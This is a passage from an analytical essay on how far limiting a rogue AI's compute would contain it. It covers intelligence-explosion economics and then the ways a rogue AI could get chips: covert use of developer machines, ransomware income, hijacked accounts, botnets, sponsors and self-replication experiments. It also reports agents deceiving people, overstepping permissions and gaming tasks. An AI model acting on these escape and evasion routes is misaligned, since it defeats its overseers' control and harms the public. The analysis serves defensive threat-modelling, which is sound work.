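Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is about half the maximum speed of one H100. The 10^13 to 10^17 range is equivalent to between 1/200 of an H100 and about 50 H100s. Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP a second, or about 500,000 H100s.

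Byrnes thinks future AI could get close to the low end. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years refining the software. Byrnes expects this to come from a new kind of AI that works more like the brain than today's language models do, needs very little compute to learn, and doesn't rely on a huge store of human text for its abilities.

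Carlsmith's middle estimate is that a brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 6×10^23 FLOP over 20 years, roughly one eight-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Sixteen H100s at maximum speed could match the brain's 20-year total in under eight months. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child, a 16-chip cap might not even prevent it from training a successor.

There are good reasons to doubt this will happen soon. Carlsmith's estimate covers only hardware, and the right software may be extremely hard to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the brain, so the first working version of a new design would probably waste a lot of computing power. Memory could also be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, a brain-sized model needs 100,000 GB, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if a mind needs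 a tiny fraction of that.

People also disagree about how quickly a new design would become efficient. Byrnes expects researchers to get close to the limit soon after they find the right approach. Others think efficiency comes from a very large number of improvements that take many thousands of person-years to discover. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favors the fast view, though only as weak evidence, because learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018 apart from the transformer design and the correct settings for it. If the slow view is right, defenders would probably see the hardware requirement falling and have years to respond. No cap on data-center chips would work for long if Byrnes is right, because ordinary gaming PCs would be enough.

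### Defenders become more efficient too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone gets more ability from the compute they already have. Those with the most compute usually reach new abilities first, and Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that they use their lead to prepare for others catching up.

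Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 H100e, defenders have a million, and methods improve threefold a year for both. After two years, the rogue AI can do with the same chips what would have taken 9,000 H100e at the start. If the defenders' stock of chips also grows 2.6-fold a year, they can do what would have taken about 61 million H100e, and the rogue AI's disadvantage grows from 1,000-fold to nearly 7,000-fold.

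This assumes that defenders can use the new methods and will spend their compute on defense, but most of that compute serves paying customers. The lead in discovering new abilities also helps less if the rogue AI has escaped with a copy of the best model, since it then starts with the same abilities as the defenders and lacks only the chips to use them widely.

Relative ability matters most when the two sides compete directly. To win a research race, outbid companies for chips or outmaneuver the people hunting it, a rogue AI has to beat opponents who are also improving. A cap on its compute can keep working in such contests even as the AI gets stronger.

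Absolute ability matters when a fixed level of ability is enough to cause the harm. If a model can design a dangerous pathogen, a better model in a government laboratory doesn't make the pathogen harmless. Defenders can still use their lead to prepare vaccines or restrict the necessary materials, but they have to finish before a model that needs less hardware can design the same pathogen.

Many cyberattacks fall in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders with stronger models can find and fix more flaws, but here the published fix itself reveals the flaw. Their extra computing power protects users only if it helps deliver the update sooner.

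## Whether an AI held to little computing power could still improve itself

People at AI companies and universities have found nearly all the improvements that let AI run on less computing power. A rogue AI could copy whatever they publish, but it could also do its own research, and the main fear is that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. If that could happen on a few hundred chips, limiting the AI's compute would achieve little. But if research takes huge numbers of experiments, the limit might keep the AI from improving much.

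Economists have studied whether AI companies could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while compute stays fixed. A rogue AI under a compute cap would be in the same position, but with hundreds or thousands of times less compute than a company.

### Research as a mix of thinking and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with one equation:

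*rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ*

- A is the quality of the algorithms. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is cognitive labor, all the thinking that people and AI workers do.
- F combines K and L into an overall amount of research effort. Doubling both doubles F.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it adds only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
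- φ (phi) is how past progress affects the search for new ideas. Below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last. Above 1, it takes less.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

The number that matters most for a compute shortage is inside F. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so a thousand extra researchers with no extra experiments add nothing. If σ is above 1, enough careful thinking can make up for a severe shortage of experiments. The exact formula is:

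*F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of experiments, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, the supply of research labor, L, depends on the algorithms. If one AI worker takes compute c to run, L is the number of human researchers plus A × inference compute ÷ c, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms let the same compute run more AI workers, who then find better algorithms. Whether this feedback loop leads to explosive growth depends on σ.

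| Ease of replacing experiments with thinking | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the growing number of AI workers run short of experiments, which caps research effort. Progress could still explode if φ were above 1, but then human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, research effort has no cap and eventually grows in proportion to A.

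To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy a lot more compute per researcher. The data cover 27 firm-years, where a firm-year is one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when pay rose 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose 2.58 percent. That suggests thinking can replace experiments quite easily.

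Whitfill and Wu then measured K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute. They calculated this number by dividing the company's experiment compute by its training compute. They made the change because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything about the best models as those models get bigger. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

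The same history can support both results because a unit of compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while an experiment at the scale of the best models got more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee, as they would if it were replacing people. But they also kept paying for large experiments as the cost rose faster than wages, which is what we would expect if those experiments were essential.

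The data are too weak to settle the matter. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiment compute was a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments in their data depends on this assumption, so they say that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research compute that year on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, or about nine times as much on experiments as on training. The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to method. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

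Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and further research, which an AI short of chips would have strong reason to do first, could improve those predictions.

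### What a thousandfold cut would do

Whitfill and Wu's equation with raw compute gives a simple answer for an AI that loses most of its chips, though they don't consider that case. Suppose a rogue AI has no human helpers, so all its workers run on chips, and defenders cut all its compute by a factor of k.

1. Experiment compute falls from K to K/k.
2. At any given level of A, the number of AI workers also falls by a factor k, because fewer chips run fewer workers.
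3. Since doubling both inputs doubles F, dividing both by k divides F by k. This is true whatever σ is, because the balance between thinking and experiments hasn't changed.
4. The rate of improvement falls by a factor of k^λ at every level of A, so the time to get from any level to any other grows by the same factor.

*time with the cut = time without the cut × k^λ*

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power at the end of 2025. A rogue AI with about 1,700 H100e would have a thousandth of that. The table shows how long it would need to make the progress that OpenAI's full fleet would make in a month.

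| Cut in compute | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 10 months | 2.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 15 years | 83 years |
| 10,000-fold | 8.3 years | 83 years | 830 years |

A thousandfold cut in compute slows progress about 32-fold if λ is 0.5 and 1,000-fold if λ is 1. Nobody has measured λ for a workforce of AIs. Whitfill and Wu assume only that it is no higher than 1. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of central estimates from three fields of AI research, and calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. With that λ, even a tenfold cut in compute would lengthen those 17 months to about 36 years.

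But a λ above 1 means that doubling the effort more than doubles the speed, which is hard to believe of thousands of near-identical AI copies that would tend to have the same ideas. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems more likely, though this is little better than a guess. A low λ would make the cut less effective, but it would also make an explosion less likely. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 0.5 when λ is 0.5, but only above zero when λ is 1.

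In this model, the conditions for an explosion don't depend on the amount of compute, so taking away chips delays an explosion but can't prevent one. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The AI's compute stays fixed. If it can use each improvement to get more chips, the delay will be shorter.
- It has no human helpers. People don't run on chips, so their work would continue after the cut. Published research is a kind of human help too, and a rogue AI could read it for free.
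- What it learns from small experiments also holds for the larger models it wants to build.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. In the version of the model that counts near-frontier experiments, cutting experiment compute and training compute by the same factor leaves the number of experiments unchanged. Only the number of AI workers falls, so the slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to k^λ. But the "frontier" for this AI is now a much smaller model, so the AI would be getting better at building small models while running on weights from a very large training run. If it needed experiments at the scale of the companies' best models, it could run k times fewer of them, and the full k^λ slowdown would apply again.

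The slowdown would be somewhat worse in practice, because small clusters get less output from each chip than large ones.

### Whether each improvement would speed up the next

If the delay is only two or three years, it matters a great deal whether progress under the cap would accelerate or peter out.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to research. Under that assumption, more thinking adds nothing, so an explosion is impossible. They apply this to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's does too. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more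 slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

The same equations imply that a rogue AI with a constant stock of chips would continue to make progress, but at an ever lower percentage rate. This is the best case for defenders, and it is probably too optimistic. Whitfill and colleagues chose the assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and better researchers can surely learn more from the same experiments.

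*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), by contrast, leaves out experiment compute. It splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the AI workforce never grows.

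Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It has to be above 1, because otherwise each round of progress yields less than the next round requires. The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Because the data are poor, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from a range that covers the published evidence. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent, which makes it the harder condition to meet. A fall of only about 6 percent from the central estimate of the efficiency return would rule out an explosion.

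Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent isn't a probability, and it would be even less reliable as one for a rogue AI. The model assumes that research requires every task and that people do the tasks AI can't. An AI without human help would therefore make no progress until it could do every task itself, and Tadepalli says the model isn't suited to that case. A rogue AI might get around this by hiring people who don't know who they are working for.

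Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how close AI companies are to the point where AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. By their calculation, this would happen if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

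The actual gain seems to be about 9 percent per point. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points Claude models had risen since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models.

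A rogue AI that fell short of 15 percent could still improve, but each doubling of its efficiency would take longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates of the returns to AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but all of them come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the gains attributed to research probably came from the extra chips or depended on them. Chan and colleagues say that the returns would be lower if compute were fixed, and this applies especially to an AI that has very little of it.

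### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much new methods depend on scale. Earlier research had found that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years. At the smallest scale, the inventions they tested gave a combined eightfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, far below the earlier figure.

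Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 gives early transformers an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, together with the smaller inventions, brings the total to 3,360-fold.

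If future inventions follow the same pattern, an AI with few chips would gain little from them. It might not even recognize their value, because an invention as important as the transformer can look only modestly useful in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in algorithms.

This is good news for defenders, but the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than a rogue AI with little computing power could train. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2023 compute budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which was typical for a notable model that year. Eight H100s running at maximum speed could do that much work in under ten days, and 1,000 could do it in two hours. Even an AI limited to one server could therefore benefit from the scale effects the study describes. A cap would only keep the AI from inventions that help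 at much larger budgets, and nobody knows how many of those remain. The 3,360-fold figure is also a long extrapolation from tiny models, and it covers nothing invented after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a different objection, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. Those researchers had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed number of chips. An AI limited to a few thousand chips would have a very strong reason to search for such methods, and might find some that nobody has looked for.

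There is some evidence that an AI with little computing power could still improve itself. Even without counting cheaper hardware, small projects like nanochat have cut the cost of matching GPT-2 about 100-fold in seven years, a bigger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale over eleven years. But these projects were only trying to match a model from 2019, while a rogue AI would need a small-scale method good enough to beat the much larger model it already runs on. The human brain suggests that such methods exist, but we can't tell from it how long they would take to find.

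### Which improvements a small cluster can afford

A rogue AI could become more capable without training a new model. The option that takes the least compute is changing the tools and instructions around its existing model. It could write itself better search tools, keep notes between tasks, or have some copies check the work of others. It would need only inference compute to try these changes out, so a single server would be enough. Such changes can make much better use of the model's abilities without changing its weights, but the easy gains would probably run out.

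Research on faster inference also takes little compute. The AI would rewrite the code that runs its own model, time the result, and keep whichever version is faster. Each test takes seconds or minutes, and every gain immediately lets the AI run more copies of itself on the same chips. But the hardware sets a hard limit on these gains. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if a piece of code already reaches half of the hardware's maximum speed, the best possible rewrite only doubles its speed.

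Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through additional training. Memory is a bigger obstacle to this than arithmetic. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so fine-tuning all of Mistral Large 4 would take about 17,000 GB, the memory of 210 H100s. Training only a small set of added weights takes far less. The AI could attempt problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and train on its successes. Skills that can't be tested quickly, such as long-term planning, would be harder to improve this way.

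AI can already do at least some of this work without people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol did the later stages of Luna's training from a rather vague prompt. But Luna is smaller than Sol, and improving a weaker model is easier than improving oneself.

A cap on computing power most limits an AI's ability to pretrain a new model from scratch. With 1,000 H100e running at maximum speed, repeating the training of Grok 4 would take about eight years. To match Grok 4 in three months, a typical length for a large training run today, the AI would need training methods about 32 times more efficient. If efficiency improved threefold a year, reaching that level would take a little over three years, and xAI's newer models would be far ahead by then.

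Chan and colleagues think that repeated improvements to the same model might make some long training runs unnecessary, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way. An AI held to little computing power would have to rely on this approach almost entirely until it found a way to train a successor with much less of it.

### How good AI is at AI research

AI is doing a fast-growing share of research at leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

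Progress has also sped up. Tadepalli cites METR figures showing that the time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth and extra compute for the rest. AI is also playing a much bigger part in the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

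AI may be responsible for some of the recent progress, though these figures can't show how much. But OpenAI has skilled researchers directing the work and well over a million H100e, while a rogue AI under a compute cap would have neither.

Tests of AI working on its own give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but that the models solve few complex debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and those that do well on benchmarks don't always speed up real projects.

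AI does worse when it has to take a research project from question to finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but they were bad at judging when they had solved the problem, and the original researchers rejected both results. Poor judgment would be especially harmful for a rogue AI with few chips, because it would waste experiments that the AI lacked the computing power to repeat.

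Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran its own research agents without internet access so that they couldn't copy other people's solutions. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients much like those in published work. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they interpreted noisy results.

Newer models may be starting to have more ideas of their own. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules. The contest is closer than most tests to what an AI with little compute would face, since the experiments are tiny. But it is unusually easy research, with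 a clear score and results within seconds or minutes.

AI agents that do AI research don't yet benefit very much from extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements quickly at low spending, but their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run on inference and experiments, while human researchers kept finding more. At $2.74 an hour for an H100, $3,000 rents an eight-chip server for less than six days. Agents like these would stop finding improvements long before a cap of 1,000 H100e limited them. A much more capable AI would keep finding good uses for more chips, so the same cap could hold it back.

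## Where a rogue AI could get computing power, and how much

Limiting a rogue AI to 1,000 H100e is only worthwhile if the AI could otherwise get more. It could use its developer's machines undetected, rent servers, hijack other people's accounts and computers, buy chips, or find a sponsor. The table gives rough judgments of how much each source could supply to an AI about as capable as the best models of 2026.

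| Source | Plausible amount (H100e) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed use of the developer's machines | Tens in early 2026, probably more now | Staff can find it and shut it down |
| Rented servers | Up to about 5,000 | Income |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | Hundreds, for days or weeks | The account's owner gets the bill |
| Hijacked home computers and devices | Up to about 5,000 on paper, far less in practice | Small memories, slow links, owners switching off |
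| Bought chips | Hundreds | Price, and the need for human helpers |
| A company or state sponsor | Tens of thousands or more | The sponsor's willingness |

### Inside the developer's own data centers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

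One test suggests that a rogue AI could secretly use only a very small share of its developer's computing power. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes the result as an unnoticed foothold big enough for about one copy of a frontier model. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). At 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters fill 2,500 GB, which takes five servers with eight H100s each. Those 40 chips would be about one thirty-thousandth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Rein expected the company to catch a rogue model within days, or weeks at most, once it tried to do anything significant.

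The agents' main weakness was judgment. When progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting around the company's monitoring, and the models could barely tell which plans were effective.

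METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. At least for the models METR studied, an agent therefore seems more likely to use a few extra chips without permission to finish a task than to secretly build up computing power for the long term.

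The companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and METR let them redact information about themselves. The findings are also becoming outdated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face together.

### Renting servers, and the income it takes

Outside the developer's data centers, a rogue AI with money could rent. A month has about 730 hours, so:

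*chips rented = monthly income ÷ (hourly price × 730)*

EconoTimes reported a price of $2.74 an hour for actual H100 rental deals in October 2026. At that price, one H100 costs $2,000 a month, and a budget of $10 million a month would cover 5,000. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, the same budget would cover about 3,900.

A rogue AI could buy chips with money from crimes such as ransomware, in which attackers lock victims' files and demand payment to release them. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that one ransomware gang, LockBit, had collected at least $500 million, or about $10 million a month over four years. LockBit had to share this with the many hackers who carried out its attacks, but a rogue AI that did all the work itself could spend everything on chips. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments worldwide totaled about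 $814 million in 2024.

The table converts these incomes into H100s at $2.74 an hour, then into workers at 15 per H100e, the central estimate in Epoch AI's very wide range.

| Monthly income | H100s rented | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 8 | 120 |
| $1 million | 500 | 7,500 |
| $10 million (LockBit's average) | 5,000 | 75,000 |
| $68 million (all ransomware in 2024) | 34,000 | 510,000 |

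Even the amount in the last row is less than 0.1% of the world's roughly 50 million H100e. One big theft could pay for more computing power for a while. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would be enough to rent 62,000 H100s for a year, but stolen cryptocurrency is hard to turn into money that a cloud company will accept.

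Earning money may be harder for an AI than breaking into computers. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Another AI, running a shop in San Francisco, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Newer models would probably do better, and a rogue AI only has to find one method that works and repeat it.

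A rogue AI doing honest work would also have to compete with other AIs. Mistral already sells Mistral Large 4's output for roughly what a rogue AI would pay to produce it on rented H100s. The rogue AI would have little or no profit to fund its growth unless it passed for a human worker, turned to crime, or could do something that the models on sale couldn't.

A large renter would also have to find enough available chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand in 2026 that raised H100 rental prices by 40 percent. Cloud companies that check customers' identities would block some rentals too.

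### Stolen accounts, bought chips and sponsors

A rogue AI that hijacked a cloud account wouldn't have to pay for computing power, but the account's owner would get the bill and have good reason to complain. METR was a victim of this kind of theft, according to GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000*. An API key works like a password that lets a program use an AI service. If the figure is in dollars, that would be enough to rent 300 H100s for a month. However, the credits only pay for the provider's models on the provider's chips. A rogue AI could have put those models to work, but it couldn't have run its own weights. An account with a company that rents out servers would be more useful to it.

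Buying chips takes much more money upfront than renting them. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000, not including the server. At $30,000 each, $10 million buys about 330 H100s or rents 5,000 for a month. Buying becomes cheaper than renting only after 15 months, or later once electricity and servers are included. A rogue AI might still prefer to own some chips, since no cloud company could switch them off. It would need people to receive, install and maintain the machines. Running 330 chips would also take as much electricity as about 500 homes use. Purchases of this size could easily go unnoticed, because smugglers have already moved far more chips past export controls.

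A sponsor could supply more computing power than all the other sources combined, even with a single data center the size of Colossus 1. If China has a tenth of the world's stock, one percent of its share is about 50,000 H100e. A government might lend chips because it thinks it controls the AI, or because it wants the AI's help against a rival. A company might host the AI without knowing it. This source depends more on human decisions than the others do, so its size is the hardest to predict.

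### Hijacked home computers and devices

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that one botnet, 911 S5, had included Windows computers at more than 19 million internet addresses. In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google said that another, BADBOX 2.0, included more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes.

Botnets are less powerful than these numbers suggest. Smominru, a botnet that secretly mined cryptocurrency, had over 526,000 Windows machines when the security company Proofpoint described it in January 2018. It had earned around $3 million in about eight months, which at today's rents would pay for only about 200 H100s over the same length of time. This comparison is rough, because mining cryptocurrency and running AI are different jobs.

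A botnet's usefulness for AI depends mostly on how many of its machines have a good graphics chip (GPU), and there seems to be no reliable count. TV boxes don't have one, and office computers rarely do. A botnet of a million home PCs would supply 5,000 H100e on paper if 5 percent of them had a top gaming card, which does about a fifth of an H100's arithmetic, and owners left their PCs on half the time. The 5 percent is a guess and probably too high.

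A gaming card can run a small model by itself, so this botnet could run about 25,000 copies at once. But a model that small is perhaps a year or more behind the best models on long tasks. To run a larger model, the AI would have to split each copy across several machines, which scattered hardware does badly.

In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined the extreme case. Nolan reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory and costing about $55. The model ran, but slowly. At the same ratio of model size to boxes, Mistral Large 4 would need about 600 boxes.

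Distance would make this much slower. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every piece of the model before the next can start. If the boxes were in different homes and each handover took 30 milliseconds, 15 boxes would need about half a second per token and 600 boxes would need 18 seconds. In a single conversation, the 600 boxes would take 50 days to write as much as a person thinks in a working day. They could work on many conversations at once, but each would be just as slow.

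Boxes also go offline when someone unplugs them or the Wi-Fi fails. If each box is available 99 percent of the time, all 15 are available together 86 percent of the time, but all 600 only 0.2 percent of the time. Keeping spare copies of every piece would help, but it would require more boxes.

### Training over the internet

Training a model is harder to spread across machines than running one, because the machines have to keep sharing their changes to the weights. One full set of 16-bit changes to Mistral Large 4 would be 2,100 GB, which would take almost four days to send over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second. Newer methods partly solve this by sharing changes rarely and compressing them heavily.

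In May 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had improved using chips around the world. Those chips generated practice answers, which takes only inference, while a central group of machines updated the weights. In March 2026, participants in the Covenant-72B project went further and pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections.

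Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B used roughly 5×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The participants used servers full of data-center chips rather than home PCs. A rogue AI with scattered servers could probably fine-tune itself across them, since much of the work is writing and checking answers. Pretraining a model to rival the best would still take far more chips than a rogue AI is likely to have.

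### Tests of self-replication

A rogue AI can only use hijacked machines if it can get a working copy of itself onto them. In 2025, *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks that involved obtaining resources, copying out model weights, setting up on new machines and staying there. None of the models was a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly.

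A year later, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had agents complete the whole chain. An agent broke into a computer, installed a model and started a copy, which could then attack the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Agents can't access the weights of these closed models, so they installed an open model, Qwen, instead. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33 percent of attempts, using a single older data-center chip.

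The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate a year earlier was 6 percent. In one run, Qwen left working copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and each successful jump took about 50 minutes. Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is an upper limit, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weakly defended machines with suitable chips. In the real tests, the researchers told the agents which computers to attack. One critic, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

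Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. The worm reasoned using an open model running on hijacked GPUs. Over seven days it spread to an average of 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network. The researchers had given the machines common, real-world security flaws. They made no effort to hide the worm, so a company that monitored its systems closely would probably have noticed it, but many companies don't.

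Zhou and Freeman tested whether the same thing could happen on household devices, using eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

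Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that they had told the AI to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". These are good reasons not to take the result as a forecast that AI will spread widely among household devices. They matter less to the question of whether a model can set up a copy of itself on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine hardware types.

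Zhou and Freeman expect such an AI to spread slowly, doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of targets, the number of infected devices would grow from one to a million in two months. Defenders would have several weeks to react but no central machine to switch off.

### Whether people could shut it down completely

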